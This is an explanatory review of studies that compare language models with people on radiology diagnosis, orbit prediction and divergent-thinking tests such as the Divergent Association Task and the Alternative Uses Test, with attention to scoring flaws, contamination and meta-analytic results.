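*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five general-purpose models on 50 images: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each image had a single correct diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The people and models gave one diagnosis per image, which earned a full point, half a point or nothing. The researchers ran every model three times and averaged its scores. They deliberately chose hard cases, so the results do not describe performance in everyday radiology.

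In November 2025, the team tested one more model on the same images, which it had kept private, and reported the result in Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues' *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

| Reader | Tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 2025 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, high reasoning setting | November 2025 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web version | November 2025 | 51% |
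| Radiology trainees | 2025 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |

The claim that Gemini 3.0 Pro surpassed the trainees may not hold, because the original paper's figures for the trainees are inconsistent. It gives their overall score as 45%, but their scores by type of image (57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays) average 56% when weighted by the number of images. If the breakdown is right and the total is wrong, Gemini scored below the trainees in one test and matched them in the other. The radiologists' figures have a similar but smaller discrepancy, with a breakdown that averages about 87%.

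One of the images showed acute appendicitis. GPT-5 failed to locate the appendix, considered two kinds of bowel obstruction and Crohn's disease, and settled on an obstruction. Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, described the swelling around it and ruled out several similar conditions before giving the right answer. GPT-5 surely had enough text about appendicitis in its training data to recognise a written description. Its mistake began when it misread the image, as models also did with puzzles presented as images.

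The team's second version of the test has 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earns the full ten points, a confident wrong answer loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000. A reader who answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong would score 400. A reader who confidently gets 100 right and 20 wrong, and says "I don't know" on the other 80, would score 800.

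Human experts scored 988.7 on this measure, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the experts on accuracy alone, so much of the remaining difference comes from models guessing when they should have held back. The Decoder reports that several would have scored much higher if they had guessed less. On BrainBench, by contrast, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. But the BrainBench researchers read confidence directly from the probabilities, while the radiology models had to state theirs on a scale from 0 to 4. Newer models are already in use, and the accuracy gap closed fast enough during 2025 that the human lead may not last.

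Results on other sets of images vary widely. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on 95 cases from the 2024 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, about as well as two senior radiologists. Its successor, o3, scored only 23% on Radiology's Last Exam. How a model compares with radiologists evidently depends heavily on which images the testers choose.

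Systems built for radiology may also do better than general-purpose ones. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, from the company that makes the system, says the system was the only one tested to reach the pass standard on a simulated British radiology exam. *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that *Science* has published work on a Chinese imaging system and calls the system the first general-purpose one at expert level. However, in the second version of Radiology's Last Exam, the models trained for medical use tended to answer nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

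### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A system can predict well without having found why its predictions work. For example, in the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained those paths with a law of gravity, which also applies to falling objects and many other things that Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

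Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits also learns Newton's laws. They simulated solar systems with one to ten planets, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and turned the coordinates into tokens. Then they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token. It had 109 million parameters, and its training data consisted of ten million of these sequences, with no words or equations.

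It became an excellent Kepler. On solar systems it had not seen, its error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had stayed where it was. (The measure is squared error, which exaggerates such ratios.)

Next, the researchers gave the model a little extra training on a new task, which was to output the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force is

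F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. A model that already represented orbits in Newton's terms should need only a few examples to learn this. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor.

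They then repeated the exercise on about 10,000 simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

which contains neither the distance nor the second mass, so the force would be the same however far the planet was from the sun. Another was the sine of the distance plus 8569.2 plus 1/m₁. When the researchers gave a simple comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

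Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves until nearly all their top predictions were legal. When they gave one of these models extra training to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. The model had kept what it needed to predict the next move but lost some other information about the board. A model trained to predict orbits may likewise keep what it needs to predict the next position.

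### Objections to the orbit experiment

The transformer may not have had the information it needed. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its path, just as a heavy ball and a light one fall at the same rate. But the force on the planet depends on its mass, so no one could work out that force from the positions alone. The comparison program received the masses, which gave it a large advantage.

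Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this objection. They included two true force values from every test system in the extra training, so that only the distance was left to account for. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion. The formula was again wrong. In it, the force fell off exponentially with distance and depended on only one of the masses.

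The strange formulas are also weaker evidence than they seem. A program that searches for a formula will find one even if the predictions are mostly noise. Five different formulas could mean that the model applies a different law to each sample, or just that it predicts forces badly and the search fits the errors. Vafa and colleagues carefully write that the transformer extrapolates "as if" it constructs different laws. In either case, the model did not use Newton's law on the new task.

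A deeper disagreement is over what counts as having learned a law. Other researchers check whether they can read quantities, such as the state of a game board, from a network's internal numbers. A model might contain the right quantities and still fail to use them after a little extra training. Vafa and colleagues reply that people want to use these models for new tasks, so what matters is how a model handles them. That is a good reason to care about the test, but failing it does not prove that the network contains nothing of Newton's laws. Neural networks do not always fail, either. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work by Pablo Lemos and others in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

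The result is hardest to extend to large language models, whose training text states Newton's law repeatedly. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet around a sun, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. In the paper's example, the value is 0.0000291 at (−26.06, −7.01), where the planet's squared distance from the sun is about 728. The squared distance at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), is about 657. Anyone who guessed that the values follow the inverse-square law would multiply 0.0000291 by 728/657 and get 0.0000323. The models mostly did poorly, and the formulas fitted to their answers did not match Newton's law.

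All three could have recited the law if asked, but did not recognize that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, though, and the models date from 2025. Systems that can now prove new theorems may well spot an inverse-square law in a column of numbers.

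## Naming ten unrelated words

Tests of divergent thinking are harder to score than grid puzzles or medical cases because they have no right answers, and traditionally people had to judge how original each response was. The Divergent Association Task (DAT) avoids this by asking for single words and having a computer measure how far apart they are in meaning. The psychologist Jay Olson developed it for people, and Olson, Nahas and colleagues gave it to 8,914 participants in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (2021). Researchers now often use it to compare people with language models.

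### How the test works

The ten nouns have to differ in all their meanings and uses. Each must be a single English word and cannot be a name or technical term. People must think of the words on their own rather than list objects around them. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (2024), participants took just over two minutes on average.

A scoring program then looks up each word in GloVe, which represents every word as a vector, a list of 300 numbers. The numbers reflect which other words tend to appear near that word in a very large collection of web text. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts and get similar vectors, while those for "cat" and "thimble" are further apart. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors v_i and v_j:

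sim(i, j) = (v_i · v_j) / (|v_i| |v_j|)

The score for a list of N words is

score = 100 − 100 · [2 / (N(N − 1))] · Σ_{i<j} sim(i, j)

The program averages the similarity over all pairs of words, multiplies by 100 and subtracts the result from 100 to get the score. Suppose a list has only three words, and the similarities of its three pairs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The average is 0.2, so the score is 100 − 20 = 80.

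The standard procedure scores the first seven valid words, so an occasional misspelling doesn't spoil a list. Seven words make 21 pairs. If one pair has a similarity of 0.8 instead of 0.2, the score drops by 60/21, or about 3 points. Many of the reported gaps between people and models are about this size.

The program measures shared context, which is not quite the same as meaning. Opposites such as "light" and "darkness" count as close because people use them in similar sentences. The test is also narrow. "Our task measures only a sliver of one type of creativity," Olson says in Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021).

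### Models among 100,000 people

The largest comparison is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026). Its 100,000 participants came from five English-speaking countries and were evenly split between men and women and across five age groups. They all came to the test's own website, often through news articles or social media, so they may have been more interested in creativity than most people. Each model wrote 500 lists, each in a new conversation.

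GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Google's GeminiPro was about level with it. GPT-4-turbo, a later release than GPT-4, did worse. The researchers also tested a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several of which beat the human average, but none beat the average of the top half of people.

This is compatible with another result from the same study, in which GPT-4 averaged 85.6 at a temperature of 1.5, higher than 72% of the human scores. In a bell curve, the average of the top half lies about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, near the 79th percentile. A model at the 72nd percentile falls short of that, even though it outscores many of the people in the top half. The comparison with the top half also used each model's default temperature, so it did not include the 85.6 average.

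The published article is more cautious than Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues' 2024 preprint, *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*. The preprint's summary says that models can surpass people in divergent association and creative writing, but does not compare models with the top half of people. The article adds that comparison and says that further investigation is needed before reading models' scores as "creativity" in the human sense. Olson, a co-author, says in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that "there's a big chunk of people that can outperform them on this task."

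Comparing a model's average score with the average for the top half of people gives people some advantage. The researchers ranked each person by a single list, so some people reached the top half partly by luck and would score lower on a second attempt. A model's average includes its worst lists as well as its best.

Newer models have probably passed this mark. Schapiro and colleagues gave the DAT to 55 models, and the highest scorer, GPT-5.4, averaged 91.7 on the GloVe scale. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a human average of 80.86 and a standard deviation of 6.58, from 26,585 people in 159 countries or regions. If those scores follow a bell curve, GPT-5.4's average is well above that of the top half of people (about 86) and close to that of the top tenth (about 92).

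However, Schapiro and colleagues left the rule against technical terms out of their instructions, and GPT-5.4's most frequent word was "quasar", an extremely bright object at the centre of a distant galaxy. GloVe can also inflate the scores of rare words. GPT-4-turbo averaged 87.9 in this study, higher than GPT-4 scored at its highest temperature in the earlier one, so differences in instructions and settings can matter as much as differences between models.

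Average human scores also vary between samples. The 2024 comparison with GPT-4 reports an average of 76.95, almost 4 points below the one Zhuo and colleagues report. A model that scored 79 would beat the human average in only one of the two studies.

### Similar averages, fewer words

Dawei Wang, Difang Huang, Haipeng Shen and Brian Uzzi published another large comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covered 9,198 people and 215,542 responses from models, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *揭示人类与大语言模型发散性创造力的本质差异与协作潜力* (2025). HKU Bulletin gives an average score of about 79 for both people and models. The academy's English summary also calls the averages "comparable", but its Chinese summary, *人类与大语言模型发散性创造力的大规模比较研究* (2025), says that people scored slightly higher. That difference would matter little beside the spread of the human scores, which ran from about 35 to 95, while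 the models' scores ran from about 70 to 85.

Some people scored much better than the models in the study and others much worse, though a score of 35 may come from someone who misunderstood the task or didn't try. The difference in vocabulary is harder to dismiss. When the researchers drew 1,000 words at random from the human answers and 1,000 from the models', the human sample contained 577 different words and the models' sample only 181.

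Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the same kind of repetition. GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%, while GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90%. Among people, the most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of lists. A reader can't see this repetition in a single GPT-4 list, and the DAT doesn't measure it because it scores each list separately.

Shen attributes the equal averages to models learning from human data, which should make them score the same as people on average. This cannot be the whole explanation, because larger models score higher than smaller ones. Zhuo and colleagues collected 700 lists from each of 35 models, ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Within a family of models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 1.5 points, although the gains shrank among the largest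 models. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) tested 14 models on the DAT and on a test of unusual uses for objects, and found no evidence that models had become more creative over time.

### What temperature does to the score

Results from GPT-4 give some support to the belief that a higher temperature makes a model more creative. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues collected 500 lists from it at each of three temperatures (0.5, 1.0 and 1.5). As the temperature rose, its average score increased and it repeated itself less. Its film synopses and very short stories also combined words that were further apart in meaning at higher temperatures, but its haikus did not.

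In Wang and colleagues' study, raising the temperature helped only up to a point. Beyond that, the models' answers became more novel but less coherent, and eventually turned into nonsense. Telling a model to answer as a "genius" did not reliably help.

The effect of temperature also differs between models. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) tested several model families at the same three temperatures, where the models allowed it. Scores rose with temperature in some families and fell in others. The researchers measured distance with Sentence-BERT, which is newer than GloVe and less sensitive to word rarity, so their results are not directly comparable with GPT-4's.

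Raising the temperature did not make GPT-5.4's lists more varied. Schapiro and colleagues collected 40 lists at each setting, and "quasar" appeared in 39 of them at a temperature of 1.0 and in all 40 at 2.0. The number of different words went from 98 to 99. The setting may have had no effect on this model, since the earlier GPT-5 did not let users choose a temperature.

A higher temperature can raise a model's DAT score without making the model more inventive, because it makes the choice of words more random. Randomly chosen words are usually unrelated, and the DAT gives higher scores to less related words. If the temperature rises further, the model starts to produce fragments that are not words.

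### High scores without creativity

Nakajima and colleagues drew ten nouns at random from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, and repeated this 500 times. No family of models scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature setting.

They also asked the models to write ten words that would maximise their "Divergent Association Task (DAT) score", without explaining how the scoring worked. Most model families scored higher with this request than with the normal instructions. Their training data evidently included descriptions of the test, which is a form of contamination even if it included no high-scoring lists.

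Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that scores even higher. It chooses from about 42,000 nouns, picking the first at random and then repeatedly adding the noun with the lowest average similarity to those already on the list, until it has ten. Over 120 runs it averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the 55 models and 78.4 for people. The program's and models' figures average the results of three scoring systems, while the human figure uses only GloVe, so the gap between the program and people is approximate.

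One could object that the program cheats, since it consults the distances used in scoring. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues point out that language models have no direct access to those distances, so their high scores are not trivial. Models also scored higher with the DAT instructions than when the researchers asked only for a list of ten words, which shows that they were responding to the task.

The objection is fair for the program's score, but not for the random nouns, which involved no cheating. They show that the DAT depends on a difficulty that people have and machines need not have. After writing "cat", a person tends to think of dogs, milk and mice, and has to get past them to find an unrelated word. A random draw has no such associations. Like the digit span test, the DAT may therefore be a reasonable test for people but a poor one for machines.

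A model can also score well by learning one good list. Schapiro and colleagues collected 40 DAT lists from each of five small models before post-training and another 40 after. Post-training raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the average number of different words from 296 to 97, out of a possible 400. In an extreme case, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B used only 13 different words across its 40 lists after post-training, with "basket" in every one, and still scored 84.0, above the human average.

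### What the scores predict

Psychologists usually validate a creativity test by checking whether people who score well on it also do well on other creative tasks. The evidence for the DAT in people is moderate. Schapiro and colleagues cite correlations of 0.32 to 0.51 with the Alternative Uses Test, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That test correlates at only about 0.2 with people's reports of their own creative achievements, and so accounts for about 4% of the variation in those reports.

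Schapiro and colleagues ran the same kind of check on models, using seven existing benchmarks. A more capable model may do better on everything, so a simple correlation could mislead. They therefore also used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to predict its score on each benchmark, and checked whether the creativity tests could explain the differences between predicted and actual scores. The table shows the results for the DAT and for the three-word puzzles of the Remote Associates Test (RAT).

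| Benchmark | DAT | DAT, allowing for general ability | RAT | RAT, allowing for general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing, votes by users | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Creative writing, graded by Claude | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Stories with required elements, graded by several models | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Diversity across answers, Hivemind | 0.30 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
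| Diversity across answers, NoveltyBench | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Combining unrelated concepts | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Research ideas | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

DAT scores predicted creative writing on all three benchmarks, even allowing for general ability. This is surprising, since randomly drawn words can score well on the test. Perhaps models that can produce many distant words on request also write less predictable prose. But language models graded two of the writing benchmarks, so those correlations partly reflect the kind of writing that models rate highly.

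The RAT also seemed to predict good writing, but the relationship largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for general ability. Strong models solve nearly all the word puzzles (GPT-4.1 got 29 out of 30) and also tend to write better, so the two scores rise together without the puzzles measuring anything specific to creativity. The puzzles come from a set published in 2003, so some models may have seen the answers.

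Neither test predicted how much a model's answers to the same open question would differ from each other. Only about 25 models had scores on each diversity benchmark, so the study could have missed a weak relationship, but the raw word lists also suggest that a high score doesn't mean varied answers. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score of the 55 models but used fewer than 100 different words in 40 lists, while Cohere's Command R+ ranked 14th and used 351.

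### Adding a relevance requirement

The DAT measures novelty but not usefulness, the other half of the usual definition of creativity. Nakajima and colleagues designed the Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT) to correct this. The test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible but still related to a cue word. For "rock", a list might include "guitar", "cliff" and "cradle", which are far apart in meaning but each relate to a sense of the cue, while "quasar" would be harder to justify because its connection to the cue is weaker.

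The CDAT measures the distances between the words in the same way as the DAT. It also gives each list a relevance score, which is the average of

100 · (1 + sim(cue, word))

over the first seven valid words. A word with zero similarity to the cue gets 100, and one with a similarity of 0.4 gets 140. To qualify, a model's lists must be clearly more relevant, on average, than random nouns. The researchers then rank the qualifying models by how far apart their words are.

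Nakajima and colleagues used 539 cues, and every model qualified. Smaller, faster models generally did better. The larger ones kept closer to the cue but gave words that were more alike. The researchers suspect that size and post-training both push models towards safe, predictable answers, though they did not test this. In a small comparison with 99 lists from 11 people, the smaller models were closer to people on novelty than the larger ones were.

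The relevance requirement is lenient. Once a model's words are more relevant to the cue than random nouns, extra relevance doesn't raise its score, so a model whose words barely fit the cue can outrank one whose words all fit well. This may be why the CDAT predicted writing performance less well than the plain DAT when Schapiro and colleagues tried it with 50 cues. Its correlations with the three writing benchmarks were 0.00, 0.04 and 0.29, none statistically significant. The relevance score alone did better on the first two benchmarks, with correlations of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.21.

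## Listing unusual uses for everyday objects

In the Alternative Uses Test (AUT), people list unusual uses for a common object such as a brick, a fork or a shoe. The test comes from the psychologist J. P. Guilford's work in the 1960s and is still the most widely used test of divergent thinking. Random nouns can score well on the Divergent Association Task, but an AUT answer has to describe something a person could do with the object. This requirement is a weak test of usefulness, because the usual instructions allow silly or impractical ideas.

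### Four scores for one list

Suppose someone lists six uses for a brick: build a wall, build a barbecue, prop open a door, hold down papers, grind it up to make a dye, and stack several for a giant game of Jenga. (The last two are adapted from examples in Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*.)

Fluency is the number of ideas, here six. Flexibility is the number of different kinds of idea, here four, because the wall and the barbecue are both building projects, and the door and the papers both use the brick's weight. Elaboration is the amount of detail, which researchers often measure by counting words. "Grind it up, mix the powder with oil and paint a sunset" is more elaborate than "make a dye", but the basic idea is much the same. Originality is how novel the ideas are, and most comparisons between people and models depend on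 it.

Human raters usually score originality from 1 to 5, based on how uncommon, remote from ordinary uses, and clever an idea is. The oldest automatic method, like the Divergent Association Task, uses semantic distance, but measures it between the object and the answer. For "shovel" and "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase", the similarity is 0.37, so the distance is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63.

Newer scorers are language models trained to imitate human ratings. One, OCSAI, was trained on 27,217 rated AUT answers. Its scores have correlated with human ratings at up to 0.81, compared with 0.20 for semantic distance. Another, CLAUS, was trained on 136,621 answers in 12 languages.

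### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Early results favoured people. In a 2022 experiment by Stevenson and others, 42 psychology students gave more original, surprising and varied answers than GPT-3, although GPT-3's were more useful (reviewed in Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026, *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*). In 2023, Haase and Hanel compared 100 people with six chatbots, including GPT-4, and found no overall difference in originality. About 9% of the people did better than the chatbots.

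Later that year, Koivisto and Grassini reported an advantage for AI in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (2023). They gave 256 people 30 seconds each to think of uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Three chatbots (ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4, and Copy.ai) took the same test 11 times each. The researchers told the chatbots how many ideas to give, to match the human lists, and limited each idea to three words. Six raters scored all the answers without knowing that some came from chatbots.

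The chatbots' ideas averaged 2.91 out of 5 and the people's 2.47, which works out to a Hedges' g of about 0.95. The chatbots also led, by 3.61 to 3.18, when the researchers counted only the best idea in each list. But a person got the highest single score for every object except the box. For the box, one GPT-3.5 session and one GPT-4 session each reached 4.83, while the best person reached 4.67. People had more chances to get the highest score, since there were 256 of them and only 33 chatbot sessions.

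Some of the chatbots' lead came from avoiding bad answers. In 7% of the human lists, even the best idea scored below 2, and none of the chatbots' lists did that badly. But the chatbots stayed ahead even when the researchers left out the lowest-scoring people. GPT-4 did particularly well with the human raters. When the object was a box, they preferred its "cat amusement park" to "cat playhouse", which GPT-3.5 and a person had both suggested.

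*The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, by Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, reported in 2024 that GPT-4 clearly outperformed people. The researchers gave 151 people three minutes per object to list unusual uses for a fork and a rope, and told GPT-4 to produce as many uses as each person had. GPT-4's average semantic distance was 0.84 for the fork and 0.79 for the rope, compared with 0.79 and 0.68 for people. However, GPT-4's answers averaged 15.5 words and people's averaged 3.4, and no human raters scored the ideas.

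Wording can change semantic distance without changing the idea. Koivisto and Grassini noticed that adding "DIY" to an answer raised its score, although a "DIY cat bed" is the same use of a box as a "cat bed". The chatbots used "DIY" 14 times and the much larger group of people only twice, so the researchers deleted it before scoring. GPT-4's answers in the 2024 study were longer, so wording could affect their scores more.

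Time matters too, because people tend to think of obvious uses first and more original ones later. A limit of 30 seconds may cut them off too early. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) repeated Koivisto and Grassini's test with 50 people. They gave another 50 people two minutes per object and told them that quantity mattered as well as quality. The chatbots had better average scores in both versions, but with the extra time and new instructions, people's best ideas were no longer significantly worse than the chatbots'.

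A group of 50 is too small to rule out a modest difference between people and chatbots, so that result does not show that they were equal. The raters also agreed poorly with each other (0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers changed the time limit and the instructions together, so the experiment cannot show which change helped.

### More and less creative students

The 2026 study by Domanti and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4o with 81 psychology students on listing uses for a shoe and a fork. The researchers opened 81 separate chats, each standing in for one participant. Two trained raters scored all the answers without knowing where they came from. The researchers then split the students into a more creative half and a less creative half.

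The more creative students averaged 2.11, compared with 1.99 for ChatGPT and 1.97 for the less creative students. One of the more creative students suggested using a fork as a bridge in an anthill, while one of the less creative students suggested painting with a fork.

This ranking comes partly from how the researchers split the students. They used the same originality scores that they then compared with ChatGPT's, so the upper half was bound to score well. All the students together averaged about 2.04, slightly above ChatGPT. The differences are also tiny, because the raters gave 94% of all answers a score of 2.

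On each participant's three best ideas alone, the more creative students averaged 2.59, ChatGPT 2.25 and the less creative students 2.00. ChatGPT had more chances to produce a good idea, since it listed about 44 uses per chat for the two objects together, compared with 19 for the more creative students and 12 for the less creative ones.

### What longer answers do to automatic scores

The same team tested whether automatic scorers favour detailed answers. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) had OCSAI, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o itself score the 4,813 answers from that experiment. They then reduced each answer to its core idea and had it scored again. This reduction would remove everything but the name from an answer they cite from another study, which turns a shoe into a "Portable Zen Garden" and describes the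 sand, the pebbles and a rake made from toothpicks.

| Scorer | What it scored | ChatGPT-4o | More creative students | Less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Full answer | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| OCSAI | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Full answer | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
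| ChatGPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |

(These averages are over answers, so the human ratings differ slightly from the averages over students. The researchers divided the students again for each scorer.)

When they scored the full answers, all three automatic scorers ranked ChatGPT above even the more creative students, unlike the human raters. When they scored only the core ideas, they ranked the more creative students first, although the students' lead on OCSAI was too small to be statistically reliable. ChatGPT's scores for its own answers fell by 1.43 points, far more than its scores for the students' answers did.

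Domanti and colleagues describe the original ranking as a self-preference bias, in which automatic scorers favour machine-written text. Since the preference disappeared along with the extra detail, a bias towards elaborate answers seems a better explanation.

However, detail may sometimes make an idea original. "Garden" is a dull use for a shoe, and "portable Zen garden" is better only because of the added words. The researchers did not ask people to rate the core ideas, so nobody knows whether human scores would also have fallen. But the human raters read the same full answers as the programs and did not put ChatGPT first, so the programs' scores evidently reflected something that people valued less.

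Other studies of OCSAI seem to disagree. Tang and colleagues found that it gave higher scores to answers people had written with ChatGPT's help, but that this advantage shrank a lot after the researchers controlled for length. Arora and colleagues also reduced answers to their core ideas, but OCSAI still gave higher originality scores to ideas from ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 than to students' ideas.

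The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Arora's team compared the models with all the students together, while Domanti and colleagues reported the upper and lower halves of students separately. In the latter study, ChatGPT's core ideas scored 2.77 on OCSAI, close to the upper half (2.80) and well above the lower half (2.46), so they would probably have scored higher than the average student's ideas there too.

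Elaboration cannot explain every win for AI either. When Koivisto and Grassini limited the chatbots to three words per idea and had people rate the ideas, the chatbots still scored higher on average than the human participants.

### Remembered answers and endless lists

Researchers have used bricks, forks and ropes in this test for decades and published many of the answers. Carolus and colleagues think it highly likely that the models' training data included some of those answers. A model could then score well by repeating an idea someone gave years ago.

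Contamination is harder to detect here than in a test with an answer key, because a remembered idea and a fresh one can use the same words. Koivisto and Grassini point out that people also repeat ideas they have heard before. And a model will not necessarily reproduce an answer that is in its training data. None of these studies measured how much contamination contributed to the scores. Testing new objects with no published answers would help, though a model could still adapt a familiar use for a similar object.

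As with the Divergent Association Task, a high score can hide repetition. Moon and colleagues compared lists of uses for a brick and a knife from 241 people with lists from GPT-5-mini, measuring how far each list departed from the common groups of ideas. Among people, lists that departed further tended to get higher originality scores from CLAUS. For GPT-5-mini the relationship was slightly negative, so a high score did not indicate that a list went beyond the model's usual ideas.

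The same study tested whether the human ideas that models rarely produce are just bad. Human raters found them about as original as the human ideas closer to GPT-5-mini's. When the researchers instead compared the human ideas with lists of brick uses from 66 models, raters judged the ones further from the models' ideas to be slightly more original. This shows that a model can score higher on average and still miss good human ideas, but not that people are more original on average.

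Fluency is the least informative of the four scores for a language model. In Koivisto and Grassini's trial runs, GPT-3.5 always gave ten ideas unless told otherwise, and GPT-4 gave seven or eight. These numbers reflect how the models usually format an answer, whereas a person who stops after three ideas may have run out of time, interest or ideas. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, dropped fluency from a test of inventing words and metaphors because a model would give exactly as many answers as they requested, while a person's total would depend largely on motivation.

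### What the combined results show

A meta-analysis of generative AI and creativity combines the results of 28 studies, with 8,214 participants and models up to early 2025, to estimate overall effects. It covers the AUT along with writing, problem-solving and other tasks, and gives three main figures.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | Results combined | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of AI against people | −0.05 | 100 | 4,582 |
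| Creativity of people with AI against people without | 0.27 | 21 | 2,798 |
| Diversity of ideas from people with AI against people without | −0.86 | 6 | 1,017 |

The first figure means that AI and people scored almost the same on average, and the difference is not statistically significant. But the true effects vary widely, with an estimated standard deviation of about 1.04, so AI could be far ahead in one comparison and far behind in another.

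Much of that variation depends on the task. On the AUT, g was 0.86 in favour of AI, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI result would beat about 80% of human results. In creative writing, g was −0.72, in favour of people. The results also depend on who the people were, as AI did much better than members of the general public (0.92) but slightly worse than participants from universities (−0.22).

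Even the overall average is uncertain. The 100 results come from only 21 studies, and each result has about the same weight, so a study that reported many comparisons has more influence on the average. The analysis also found signs that small or unpublished studies were missing. A standard correction for this moved the average from −0.05 to 0.36, which favours AI.

*Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2025) combined 115 results from 17 studies published between January 2022 and January 2025. It found a small difference in favour of AI that was not statistically significant. AI's apparent advantage in originality came from a few studies with very large effects. Unlike the larger analysis, this one found no sign of publication bias.

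Neither analysis includes models released since early 2025. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) reports a newer experiment on generating ideas from users' needs. People's ideas averaged 2.57 for originality, and every model tested scored higher. But people's ideas were more feasible, a difference the AUT would hide because it allows impractical answers.

The second figure in the table, 0.27, is a small advantage for people who used AI over people who worked alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 61% of those without it. Members of the general public gained more (0.65), while academics showed no clear gain. The figure does not compare people using AI with AI alone. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a larger analysis of 44 studies, also found that people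 with AI did significantly better than people without it.

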